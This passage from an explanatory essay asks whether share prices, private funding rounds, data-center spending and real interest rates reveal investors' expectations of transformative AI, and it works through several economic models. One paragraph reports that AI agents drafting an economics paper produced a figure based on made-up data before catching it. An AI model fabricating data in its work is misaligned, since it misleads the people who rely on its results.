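Traders' incentives are another reason to think relative prices deserve more attention than price levels. One reader of Chow and colleagues' essay on the discussion forum LessWrong tentatively argued that professional traders make money by picking one share over another, so they have an incentive to get those comparisons right. Hardly anybody, the reader added, will pay a trader to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 or 10 percent to help clients decide whether to spend their savings. The argument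 fits how most investment firms earn their fees.

In practice, it is hard to know what the ratio would be if nobody expected transformative AI. Another reader pointed out that we can see Nvidia's valuation, which was then about $400 billion, but not what Nvidia would be worth in a world without AI. Barnett noted that Nvidia's shares had risen about 161 percent in less than a year, as he would have expected if investors were starting to take transformative AI seriously. But investors who expected only that many companies would buy chips for chatbots would also have bought Nvidia.

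The timing of a chip maker's profits makes this worse. Laboratories pay for their chips years before anyone finds out whether the resulting AI is aligned. If investors expected a decade of enormous spending followed by extinction, Nvidia could still pay shareholders a great deal during that decade, and its shares could rise relative to the supermarket's. The three-future example leaves this out because everything in it happens on one date. Some investors might also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI, which would raise the price for a reason that has little to do with optimism.

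### Who would receive the profits?

An AI firm could create immense wealth without paying its shareholders much of it. Suppose that only a fraction $s$ of the 500 reaches them, so that the share price is

$$100(1-T) + 125\,s\,T(1-u)$$

The price now stays flat whenever $s(1-u)$ equals 0.8. This happens if 20 percent of AI futures end in extinction and shareholders keep everything in the rest, or if nobody fears extinction but shareholders expect to lose 20 percent to a windfall tax. The forecaster cannot tell from any share price which case holds, and a relative price does not help this time. A fall in $s$ lowers the AI firm's price but not the supermarket's, so the ratio falls and the forecaster wrongly concludes that investors have lost faith in the technology.

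Governments might go much further than a 20 percent tax. Chow and colleagues think it extremely plausible that a state would try to nationalize a private company that developed truly transformative AI, in order to spread the benefits. If investors put the chance of nationalization without compensation at 30 percent in every aligned future, the expected aligned payoff would be only 87.5. Each increase in the chance of aligned AI would then lower the share price, and the investors who believe most strongly in the technology might be the most eager to sell.

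Firms can also limit their own payouts. Chow and colleagues mention the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI firms to commit in advance to giving away a large part of any extraordinarily high profits, and OpenAI's capped-profit model. OpenAI introduced the cap in 2019 and limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. It abandoned the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation that has ordinary shares and is controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests.

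A cap on investors' returns is particularly unhelpful to a forecaster because it takes effect only in the most profitable futures. Once the firm has earned enough to reach the cap, investors receive the same amount whether AI becomes a very good business or the source of most of the world's income. The price of a capped claim therefore contains almost no information about how likely the more extreme outcome is. OpenAI's new structure removes the cap, although its directors could still choose to forgo profits.

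Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its public shareholders have little say in what it does with its profits. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. On the day the shares began trading, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make sure the company's systems were safe. He said it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anyone who bought the shares knew that the company might delay a profitable product on safety grounds. If investors believe Amodei, his promise could lower the share price by postponing profits, or raise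 it by making extinction less likely.

Ownership might not survive the transition to advanced AI. A share is a legal claim that has value only while a sufficiently powerful institution enforces it. People who expect shares to keep their value argue that an AI built to follow the law and its developer's instructions would leave existing owners in place, and that those owners would have the money and influence to protect their position. Skeptics find it implausible that an upheaval larger than the industrial revolution would leave share ownership unchanged. They add that an AI aligned with humanity's interests would have no particular reason to reward whoever happened to own the right stock when it arrived.

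A share price cannot settle this dispute, because it depends on investors' own views of the dispute. A high valuation means at most that investors see a reasonable chance that AI will be powerful, that it will not kill them, that they will receive the profits, and that the money will still be useful. If they doubt any of these strongly enough, the price will be low, however confident they are about the rest.

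### Which firms have a share price at all?

When Chow and colleagues wrote in January 2023, the firms closest to the frontier were mostly private. They pointed out that if investors had expected OpenAI to build transformative AI within a year, no stock index would have shown it. Ben West, another commenter, disagreed because Microsoft, a publicly traded company, was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. He had heard rumors that Microsoft could receive up to $105 billion in return. Microsoft's market value was about ten times its annual revenue, so he estimated that the deal could add $1 trillion, or about 60 percent, to its value.

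Halperin replied that the multiple applied to annual revenue, so West would have to divide his answer by the number of years over which the money arrived. There is a simpler limit. If Microsoft could never receive more than $105 billion in total from the deal, the payments could not be worth more than that today, or about 6 percent of the company. Microsoft's shares rose by about 1 percent when it announced the deal, which West described as within the normal daily range. He took this as a sign that the market was underestimating AI, but a claim worth at most 6 percent of the company, and only if OpenAI succeeded, could hardly have moved the price much more. West did note that his figure left out what Microsoft might earn by using OpenAI's models in its own products.

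News about private firms sometimes affects the share prices of listed ones. In June 2026, Dina reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that the possible delay of OpenAI's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, had hurt the shares of banks and of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that owns part of OpenAI. Investors were reacting to when SoftBank could sell its stake and what the banks might earn in fees, so we can infer little from this about when AI will transform the economy.

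Forecasters have been able to observe a daily share price for one of the two best-known independent AI laboratories since November 19, 2026, when Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to list, on the Nasdaq. OpenAI had sent the US regulator a confidential draft of its registration in June, about a week after Anthropic did, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", as Garfinkle reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). On November 4 its president, Greg Brockman, said that the company would probably be ready to go public in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*.

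Anthropic's first day of trading shows how noisy such a price can be. The company sold its shares at $83 on Wednesday evening. The first trade on Thursday was at $111.50, 34 percent higher, and the gain later shrank to about 18 percent, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. In the three-future example, moving from no chance of transformative AI to certainty of aligned transformative AI raises the share price by only 25 percent. The real effect could be much larger, but investors are unlikely to have learned anything overnight that justified a change of this size. Professional valuations also varied. The Tech Portal cites one fair-value estimate of $92 a share and another firm's two-year target of $155.

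Several things besides beliefs about AI will affect Anthropic's share price. The offering sold only about 7 percent of the existing shares to the public. Most earlier holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders and other large holders up to a year, although exceptions let some shares reach the market sooner. Many of the people who know the company best therefore can't fully act on any doubts. If Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index, which it could do after 15 trading days, funds that copy the index will have to buy the shares whatever their managers think. Large new listings also tend to be volatile. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the bank Truist, which found that more than half of 32 of the largest IPOs lost at least half their value at some point in the first year.

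The missing baseline is a problem here too. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting the shares it has promised to employees. Its revenue in the third quarter was just under $17 billion, 47 percent more than in the second. If revenue eventually reached $500 billion a year and a fifth of that was profit, the company would earn $100 billion a year, and the offer price would be 15 times its earnings. That would make it one of the most successful companies in history, but such success wouldn't require 30 percent growth in world output or a larger change in living standards than the internet brought.

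For OpenAI, forecasters still have to rely on occasional private deals. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI confidentially files for IPO through draft S-1 submission to US SEC* (2026) describes a round in 2025 that valued the company at $300 billion and another in early 2026 that valued it at about $852 billion. In the later round, investors paid $122 billion for new shares, or about 14 percent of the company, and the $852 billion figure comes from applying the price they paid to all the other shares too. That price shows what a group of willing buyers thought on one date, after negotiating with a company that chose whom to approach.

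Pessimists have almost no influence on the price in a private funding round. Traders who think a listed firm is overpriced can borrow its shares and sell them, which pushes the price down. Those who think a private firm is overpriced can only decline to invest, so the price reflects the optimists' views. Shares sold in private rounds also often carry the right to recover the original investment before ordinary shareholders receive anything. This makes them worth more than ordinary shares, but the headline valuation prices both the same. Some investors also have other reasons to buy. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and other suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering, and they may profit from their sales to Anthropic even if its shares do badly.

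Early investors and employees sometimes sell private shares to each other between funding rounds. In April 2026 such trades valued OpenAI at about $880 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*, and Anthropic reached $1 trillion on Forge Global, one of the platforms that arrange them. These prices are more current than those of the last round, but the buyers know less than they would about a listed company. For example, a confidential filing lets a firm prepare for an IPO without publishing its accounts or a description of its risks.

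A forecaster might follow a basket of AI shares to average out the peculiarities of individual firms. This works only if the choice of firms doesn't depend on how they later performed. Suppose ten firms compete to supply AI chips, and investors know that one will end up worth 1,000 and the others nothing, but have no idea which. Ignoring discounting, each firm is worth 100 at the start. Anyone who assembles a basket of "AI companies" after the winner emerges will include it and find that its share price has risen tenfold. Yet the ten firms together were worth 1,000 throughout, so investors never became more optimistic about AI.

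Barnett's suggestion avoids the worst of this selection effect, since he named chip makers as a group before most of the rise he later pointed to. A forecaster can do the same by writing down a rule for choosing firms, applying it using only what people knew at the time, and keeping firms that later fail in the basket. This still leaves out private firms, including some of the laboratories most likely to develop transformative AI.

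### Reading the investment plans instead

Companies also reveal their expectations through what they build. Wachter and Wachter looked at the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most AI data centers. The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Their plans imply about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They ask how much more productive AI equipment must have become to justify this spending.

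The calculation assumes that firms want an amount of equipment proportional to its productivity. A quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so if the firms were only replacing worn-out equipment in 2022, they must have owned about $620 billion of it. Let $B$ be the factor by which productivity rises in the boom. The firms then want $B$ times as much equipment. In the first year they close the gap and replace what has worn out, and in each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, which gives, in billions,

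$$2452 = 620\,\big[(B - 0.75) + 3 \times 0.25\,B\big], \qquad B \approx 2.7$$

So the spending makes sense if AI equipment has become about 2.7 times as productive. The return investors demand cancels out of the calculation, as long as it is the same before and after the boom, so a forecaster can use the method without judging whether profits or discounting has the larger effect. The method also reflects some of what private laboratories expect, because the data centers are partly for them. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon in part on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips.

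AI was only about 3 percent of the economy before the boom, so a factor of 2.7 would raise GDP by just over 5 percent by 2030. That is far more than most economists' task-by-task estimates imply, but far short of transformative AI as Chow and colleagues define it. To get larger numbers, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in each of two further years. GDP rises by about 20 percent with one extra boom and 58 percent with two. They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the larger figures are scenarios they constructed rather than beliefs they found in the spending data.

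For the years after 2030, they use share prices again. Dividends on the S&P 500 index are only about 1 percent of its price. If investors require a return of about 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year, and a 4 percent annual chance of another boom would produce that growth in the AI sector. The result depends heavily on the 8 percent, which includes an assumed 5-point premium for the risk of owning shares. With a 3-point premium, the chance of a boom falls below 3 percent. A deeper doubt comes from their own model with an elasticity of one, in which the required return adjusts to growth and the valuation ratio stays at 49.5 whatever the chance of a boom. Share prices can reveal that chance in the first calculation only because the required return is held fixed.

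The spending figures are more reliable, but they show what managers believe, or at least what they are willing to bet on, and managers can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, which telecom firms built for demand that did not materialize. They also consider a race in which each firm invests as though it will win most of the market. Each firm's plan could then be reasonable on its own, even though the plans could not all succeed. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm alone, the implied boom ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so even a sole survivor would be counting on a large jump in productivity. Firms with market power might instead hold back investment to keep prices high, in which case 2.7 would be too low. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* likewise considers the spending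 a good measure of what AI firms believe but warns that the estimates depend on a range of assumptions, including ones about market power and the probability of further booms.

If the optimism turned out to be excessive, AI shares could crash even in a world where AI goes on to succeed. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which temporary enthusiasm leads to high valuations, which finance investment. If the enthusiasm lasts long enough, the later correction lowers share prices but leaves the data centers in place, and the economy stays on a path with more capital and higher wages. If the enthusiasm ends too soon, the economy returns to where it started.

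Spending plans reveal even less than share prices about unaligned AI. If firms came to believe that extinction had a 2 percent chance of happening every year, they would demand a return about 2 points higher on their equipment. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the same spending would then imply a boom of about 2.9 instead of 2.7, and the data are too rough to detect that difference. The same risk would cut the price of the share worth 16 times its dividend to about 12 times, because much of that share's value comes from dividends decades away. A server lasts about four years, so managers who expected everyone to be dead by 2035 could still expect one they bought in 2027 to pay for itself.

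## Can fear of AI push AI share prices up?

People who expect AI to take their jobs might buy shares in AI firms for that reason. If AI does replace them, the shares will probably do well, and they will have money when they badly need it. Investors pay extra for assets that work like insurance, so fear of AI can raise the price of AI shares even if nobody expects the firms to earn more.

In the three-future example, a dollar is worth only a quarter as much under aligned AI as in the ordinary future, because everyone shares in the boom. If instead a small group of owners takes the gains, and the investors who set share prices lose half their consumption, a dollar is worth twice as much to those investors as in the ordinary future, with $\gamma = 1$. The AI firm still pays 500 and the probability is still 20 percent, but the share price rises from 95 to 270. The bond price rises too, from 0.75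 to 1.10, so the price of a share measured in bonds rises from 126.7 to 245.5. A forecaster who still assumed that everyone would share in the boom would conclude that investors gave aligned AI about a 70 percent chance if humanity survives, when they actually give it 22 percent.

### Displacement risk

*Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) described this mechanism before the current AI boom. In its model, each new generation brings new technology, which puts existing firms under competitive pressure and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Investors would like to protect themselves by owning part of future innovative firms, but nobody can sell them shares in firms that don't exist yet. The paper calls the remaining danger displacement risk.

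Growth shares, which are expensive relative to a firm's current business because investors expect it to expand, offer some protection, so investors should accept lower average returns on them. This could help explain why growth shares have historically earned less than cheaper "value" shares. Gârleanu and colleagues judged the size of the risk by comparing the consumption of households from different generations, and found support for the model.

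### A model of AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies the idea to AI. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline, so its numbers are worth checking.

The model has a typical household, whose trading sets the price of public shares, and a group of AI owners, who hold private stakes that the household cannot buy. AI shares initially pay 15 percent of all dividends, and other public shares pay the rest. Every year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. If people survive it, total consumption rises by 50 percent, but the household's share of that total halves, so its own consumption falls by 25 percent (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75).

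Chen sets $\gamma$ at 4. The SDF after a singularity is then $0.75^{-4} \approx 3.2$ times its value without one. If the household puts the chance of a singularity next year at 1 percent, the risk-neutral probability is about 3.1 percent.

AI shares are good insurance because AI firms' portion of all dividends jumps from 15 to 32 percent in the first singularity. Total dividends also rise by half, so AI dividends grow to 3.2 times their old level. (This number matches the SDF only by coincidence.) Other firms' dividends grow to 1.2 times their old level, although their portion of the total falls.

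The price of a share follows from the earlier formula for a steadily growing dividend, with an extra term for the singularity. Let $q$ be the yearly chance of a singularity, $u$ the share of singularities that end in extinction, $w$ the extra weight of 3.16, and $G$ the factor by which dividends jump:

$$x = \beta(1+g)^{1-\gamma}\big[(1-q) + q(1-u)\,w\,G\big], \qquad \frac{\text{price}}{\text{dividend}} = \frac{x}{1-x}$$

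With $\beta$ at 0.96 and ordinary growth of 2 percent, the factor in front of the bracket is 0.9046. For non-AI shares, a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk give

$$x = 0.9046\,\big[0.99 + 0.01 \times 3.16 \times 1.2\big] = 0.9299, \qquad \frac{0.9299}{0.0701} = 13.3$$

This matches the figure in Chen's table. For AI shares, the table correctly gives 26.5, but putting $G = 3.2$ into the formula gives about 76. The formula assumes that AI shares have the same price relative to dividends after a singularity as before it, which would require every later singularity to more than triple AI dividends again. AI dividends can't keep growing that much, because the second singularity raises AI firms' portion of all dividends only from 32 to about 46 percent. Chen discloses the approximation, but applying the printed formula to AI shares overstates their price almost threefold.

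Pricing a claim to all dividends is a quick way to check the 26.5. Total dividends jump by a factor of 1.5 in every singularity, so the formula is exact for this claim and gives a price of 15.25 times dividends. Other shares pay 85 percent of those dividends and cost 13.26 times what they pay. That leaves (15.25 − 0.85 × 13.26)/0.15, or about 26.5, for AI shares.

### Who loses from the boom?

If the household saw no chance of a singularity, both kinds of share would cost about 9.5 times their dividends. A 1 percent chance nearly triples the price of AI shares. It also raises the price of other shares by 40 percent, because their dividends would also grow in a singularity, when the household is poor. A forecaster who looked only at the ratio between the two prices would miss the rise in other shares.

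AI shares would be worth somewhat more than other shares even without the insurance motive, because their dividends grow faster. We can separate the effect of the insurance motive from that of faster dividend growth by holding the 1 percent chance and the dividends fixed and changing only what happens to the household.

| Household consumption in a singularity | Weight on that future | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
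|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 50% | 0.2 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 1.04 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 1.22 |
| Falls 25% | 3.2 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.00 |

Most of the gap in the last row comes from the household's loss. If the household shared fully in the boom, AI shares would cost only slightly more than other shares, and both would be slightly cheaper than if a singularity were impossible. So a forecaster who sees AI shares at twice the valuation of other shares can't convert that into a probability without knowing whether the people who set the price expect AI to make them richer or poorer.

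Chen's household loses mainly because it depends on its labor income. Most people do too, but the investors who matter most for share prices may not. Wealthy people own most shares, and many of them would gain from an AI boom even if it put them out of work. If they set the price, the first row may be closer to the truth than the last. A software engineer with a modest pension has a much stronger reason to buy AI shares as insurance, but much less money to spend on them.

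Government policy could change share prices by changing the household's prospects. Chen extends the model to a tax on the AI owners' consumption after a singularity, with the revenue going to the household. Chen assumes that the household starts with 70 percent of all consumption and that 5 percent of the revenue is wasted. A 10 percent tax then shrinks the household's loss from 25 to 12 percent. At a 1 percent chance of a singularity, AI shares fall from 26.5 to 14.8 times their dividends, and other shares fall from 13.3 to 10.6. The ratio drops from 2.0 to 1.4, about the same as if the chance of a singularity had halved. The tax doesn't change dividends or anyone's beliefs about AI, but it partly insures the household, which therefore values the insurance from AI shares less.

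### Adding extinction

Chen also lets some singularities kill everyone. These are some of the results, with the chance of a survivable singularity added.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Share that are extinctions | Chance of a survivable one | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
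| 1.0% | 20% | 0.8% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

If a fifth of singularities end in extinction, AI shares fall from 26.5 to 20.5 times their dividends, while other shares fall only from 13.3 to 12.0. AI shares fall further because Chen holds the total chance of a singularity at 1 percent, so a higher chance of extinction means a lower chance of a singularity that people survive, the outcome AI shares insure against. This is consistent with the price-ratio identity, by which extinction risk cancels when we compare two claims.

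The second and fourth rows of the table both have a 0.8 percent chance of a survivable singularity and a ratio of 1.7. Prices are a little lower in the fourth row because of the extra 0.2 percent chance each year that nobody will be alive to collect returns.

Suppose instead that we start from a 1 percent chance of a survivable singularity and add the same 0.2 percent yearly extinction risk by reducing the probability of every other future by the same proportion. The ratio then falls only from 2.00 to 1.97. The extinction risk doesn't cancel out exactly because AI firms pay more of their dividends far in the future.

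### How far to trust the numbers

The model shows that fear could account for a large gap in valuations, but it doesn't estimate how much of the actual gap comes from fear. Chen chose the size of the boom, the household's loss and the growth of AI dividends for illustration. The AI shares in the model also trade at no more than 26.5 times their dividends, far below the S&P 500's ratio of around 100.

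The prices are also very sensitive to the probability. If the yearly chance of a singularity doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the price of AI shares rises from 26.5 to about 113 times their dividends. Above roughly 2.8 percent, the shares have no finite price, because the household values far-off payments so highly that the sum grows without limit. Many people who follow AI closely would put the chance of a dramatic leap well above 3 percent a year, and with these settings the model cannot produce a price at those probabilities.

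Chen compares the results with the Nasdaq Composite index, which is weighted toward technology firms and has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. That is loosely in line with a ratio between 1.3 and 2. But Chen notes that much of the Nasdaq's lead may come from higher earnings rather than higher valuations, that many of its firms have little to do with AI, and that the S&P 500 contains many of the largest AI firms.

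The way Chen produced the paper is another reason for caution. He gave a set of AI agents a page and a half of instructions, and they wrote, tested and revised the paper in a loop. He picked the best of five drafts to continue from, and corrected a few errors himself at the end. An early draft had a figure based on made-up data, which the agents later caught. In a preface he wrote himself, Chen says that Proposition 3, which is about when a household would want to block AI development, is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. The paper gives extinction a value of zero, but its formula gives every positive level of consumption a negative value, so the household would rather be extinct than alive. The share prices don't depend on Proposition 3, and the ones recalculated here agree with the table.

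### Do AI shares earn what insurance earns?

We can test whether investors overpay for AI shares as insurance against a singularity. Insurance loses its buyers money in most years, so if investors do overpay, AI shares should earn less than other shares until a singularity happens. With Chen's numbers and a 1 percent chance of a singularity, AI shares return about 5.8 percent in a year without one, and other shares return 9.7 percent. Including the rare years with a singularity, the averages are 7.3 and 9.9 percent.

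Recent returns look different. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used data from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They measured how fast AI use grew each week from January 2024 to April 2026, and how closely each firm's share price moved with that growth. The fifth of firms whose shares moved most closely with it went on to earn 0.6 percentage points more per week than the bottom fifth, or roughly 31 points a year. The gap shrank but did not disappear when they allowed for the rally in semiconductor shares.

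This is hard to reconcile with a steady insurance premium, but it doesn't rule out the insurance motive. When people become more afraid, insurance becomes more valuable and its existing owners profit. In Chen's model, if the household's estimate of the annual probability of a singularity rises from 0.5 to 1 percent, AI shares gain about 71 percent and other shares about 20 percent. A researcher who measured returns while fear was growing would find that AI shares did very well, although their expected returns from then on would be lower. Growing optimism about profits would have the same effect on measured returns. Borri and colleagues say that investors may have been revising their views about which firms AI would help or hurt, and that their data cover an early and fast-moving period.

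Their group of exposed firms also differs from Chen's AI shares. Among industries, retail moved most positively with AI use, and few people would buy retail shares to insure against a singularity. A better test would follow firms whose profits should rise when AI replaces workers, over a period when expectations about AI stayed fairly stable, but there hasn't been such a period to study yet.

### Can someone expect doom and still own AI shares?

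Fear of displacement gives people a reason to buy AI shares, and *The end times portfolio is long*, a 2024 post on the blog Model Thinking, argues that fear of extinction shouldn't make them sell. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) partly reprints the post, which considers an investor who divides their money between a safe bond, an AI share and another share. In this model, the best mix doesn't depend on how much the investor discounts the future, so even an investor who thinks doom is likely has no reason to hold a smaller proportion of shares.

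With a single risky share, the standard answer to this kind of problem is

$$\text{portion of wealth in the share} = \frac{\mu - r}{\gamma\,\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the share's expected return, $r$ the safe return and $\sigma$ the share's volatility. If the share is expected to earn 5 points more than the bond, $\sigma$ is 25 percent and $\gamma$ is 2, the investor should put 40 percent of their wealth in it. The chance of dying isn't in the formula. It does affect how much to spend. In this model, someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction every year should spend about 5 percent more of their wealth each year than someone who sees none, but should keep the same 40 percent of whatever is left in the share.

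The argument assumes that the danger is unrelated to how well AI shares do. Chen instead follows the economist Charles Jones in assuming that the danger is greatest when AI is powerful enough to produce enormous growth. An investor who agrees might want fewer AI shares, because some of the best payoffs would come shortly before a catastrophe. But if AI firms became hugely profitable for several years before the catastrophe, their shareholders would have time to spend the money.

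The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who fear AI should bet against the market. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he responds to the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some chance that it kills everyone. Chivers says betting on a fall would be a terrible idea if the economy booms and pointless if everyone dies. Cowen suggests keeping most of one's money in shares and spending 5,000 or 10,000 dollars a year on put options, which pay out if prices fall below an agreed level. He argues that many of the bad scenarios include a period of alarm before everyone dies, during which the options would pay well. Since few of the worriers buy them, he suspects they don't really expect things to go so badly.

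Cowen's advice makes sense for someone who expects a crash well before doom, but it doesn't help someone who fears losing their income in a boom. In Chen's first survivable singularity, AI shares more than double in price and other shares rise by about a fifth, so the put options would expire worthless just as the household lost a quarter of its consumption. Someone who fears doom might also avoid the options because they expect it to come without warning, or because they think the options cost too much. We therefore can't infer much about how likely people think doom is from whether they own AI shares or bet against them, because the choice depends at least as much on what they expect to happen first.

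## Do interest rates avoid the problem?

Hope and fear about AI should both raise interest rates, even though they push share prices in opposite directions. People have little reason to save for twenty years from now if they expect to be either much richer or dead by then, so they will lend only at a higher rate. A safe bond also pays a fixed amount, so a forecaster using its price doesn't have to guess what an AI firm will earn or whether its shareholders will receive the money.

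Chow, Halperin and Mazlish built their 2023 essay on this idea. Long-term interest rates were low at the time, so they concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely to arrive for decades, or the market was badly wrong.

### Two reasons not to save

The argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the return on safe lending after inflation. We can derive it from the pricing rule. A safe bond that pays one unit of consumption in a year costs $E[m]$, because its payoff is 1 in every future. Let $h$ be the extinction hazard, which for small values is roughly the chance that everyone dies within the year. Let $\rho$ be the yearly rate of impatience, and suppose that consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean $g$ and variance $v$. The SDF is zero after extinction and follows the usual formula otherwise, so

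$$\text{bond price} = e^{-\rho}\,e^{-h}\,e^{-\gamma g + \gamma^2 v/2}$$

The real interest rate $r$ is the rate at which this price grows to 1 over the year:

$$r = \rho + h + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 v$$

The first three terms are impatience, extinction risk, and growth multiplied by how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. The last term lowers the rate when growth is uncertain, because people save more to protect themselves against bad outcomes.

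Chow and colleagues give an example of the growth route. With $\rho$ at 1 percent, $\gamma$ at 1 and no uncertainty, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. In the data they collected, real rates had never gone above 5 percent.

If growth stays at 2 percent, adding an extinction hazard of 10 percent a year raises the interest rate from 3 to 13 percent.

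The uncertainty term can offset most of the growth term. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2 and investors expect growth of 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The growth term adds 10 points to the rate and the uncertainty term subtracts 8, which leaves the rate at 3 percent. Investors who were certain of 1 percent growth would also accept 3 percent. So a technology that might make people much richer or much poorer could raise average growth without raising interest rates.

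Firms' behavior may strengthen the argument. As Andrews and Farboodi explain, good news about productivity normally makes firms want to invest more, and their demand for funds pushes rates up. But if firms can't easily reverse an investment, uncertainty may lead them to wait, which pushes rates down.

All of this applies to long-term rates. Over a year or two, a central bank that sets rates too high slows growth, so high rates can go with low growth. Chow and colleagues therefore look at bonds that mature in ten years or more, which is long enough for prices and wages to adjust.

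### One number for hope and fear

Extinction risk cancels out of relative prices but still affects the price of a single bond. However, the formula adds the extinction hazard to the growth term. A rate of 31 percent could mean that investors expect 30 percent growth, or 2 percent growth and an extinction hazard of 28 percent a year (about a 24 percent chance of dying in any given year). A forecaster therefore can't tell from the rate whether investors expect aligned or unaligned AI.

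Andrews and Farboodi face this ambiguity when they interpret how bond yields moved around new AI model releases. With $\gamma$ at 2, they can explain the average movement by either a 0.049 percentage point change in expected annual growth or a 0.098 percentage point change in the annual probability of an extreme outcome (disaster or abundance). The second number is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by $\gamma$ and extinction risk by 1.

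Yields on bonds with different maturities help show when investors expect money to lose its value. If ten-year yields are normal and thirty-year yields are very high, investors probably expect this to happen between ten and thirty years from now, but the reason could be either a boom or extinction.

A normal rate is ambiguous too, because fear of extinction and fear of an ordinary disaster can cancel out. Suppose investors see a 5 percent chance of extinction before a bond matures and a 5 percent chance of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption. With $\gamma$ = 1, a dollar is worth nothing after extinction and twice its usual value after the disaster. Relative to a world without either risk, the bond's price is

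$$0.90 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 2 = 1$$

The price doesn't change at all, even though investors see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

### How much should yields rise?

The jump from 3 to 31 percent applies if investors are certain that the boom is about to start. If they were uncertain, long-term yields would change much less, because futures in which money is nearly worthless also have very little effect on bond prices.

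Suppose investors are certain that growth will rise from 2 to 30 percent in twenty years. The yearly yield on a thirty-year bond is then 12.3 percent instead of 3 percent. If they think the boom has only a 50 percent chance of happening, the yield is 5.1 percent, well below the midpoint of 7.7 percent. This is because the bond's price is an average over both futures, and nearly all of its value comes from the future without a boom.

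There is a limit to how far any belief about AI can raise a yield in this way. Let $p$ be the probability that transformative AI, good or bad, arrives before a bond matures in $T$ years. The SDF can't be negative, so even if AI makes money completely worthless, the bond loses at most a fraction $p$ of its value. Its yearly yield therefore rises by at most

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

| Chance that money is worthless when the bond matures | Rise in ten-year yield | Rise in thirty-year yield |
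|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

Chow and colleagues report that US ten-year and thirty-year real yields both ended 2022 at 1.6 percent. If investors had thought there was a 50 percent chance of money becoming worthless within ten years, the ten-year yield without AI would have had to be about −5.3 percent. Real yields had been negative earlier that year, but nowhere near that low. This supports the essay's claim that the market was rejecting the shortest timelines, as long as "rejecting" means that investors weren't confident in them. A 10 percent chance is much harder to rule out, because the yield without AI would only have had to be about 0.5 percent.

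The essay also claims that investors did not assign a high probability to transformative AI over the next 30 to 50 years, but this claim is weaker. If investors had assigned it a 50 percent chance within thirty years, the thirty-year yield without AI would have had to be about −0.7 percent. That is low, but the yield had been below zero as recently as March 2022, and the UK had sold a fifty-year real bond at −2.4 percent in the autumn of 2021. The thirty-year yield is strong evidence that investors did not assign an 80 percent chance.

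To do better, a forecaster would have to know what yields would be without AI, and an error of one percentage point in a thirty-year yield changes the inferred probability by up to 26 percentage points. For example, the US thirty-year yield rose from zero to 1.6 percent during 2022. If we attributed the whole increase to AI, we would conclude that investors had gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 38 percent chance within thirty years. A much simpler explanation is that the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to fight inflation.

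On March 31, 2026, the date of Halperin's Mercatus Center interview, yields were still lower than Silicon Valley's expectations implied. The US Treasury publishes real yields every trading day, so anyone can compare the latest figures with the table above, though the comparison will always depend on a guess about what the yield would be without AI.

### Growth and interest rates across countries

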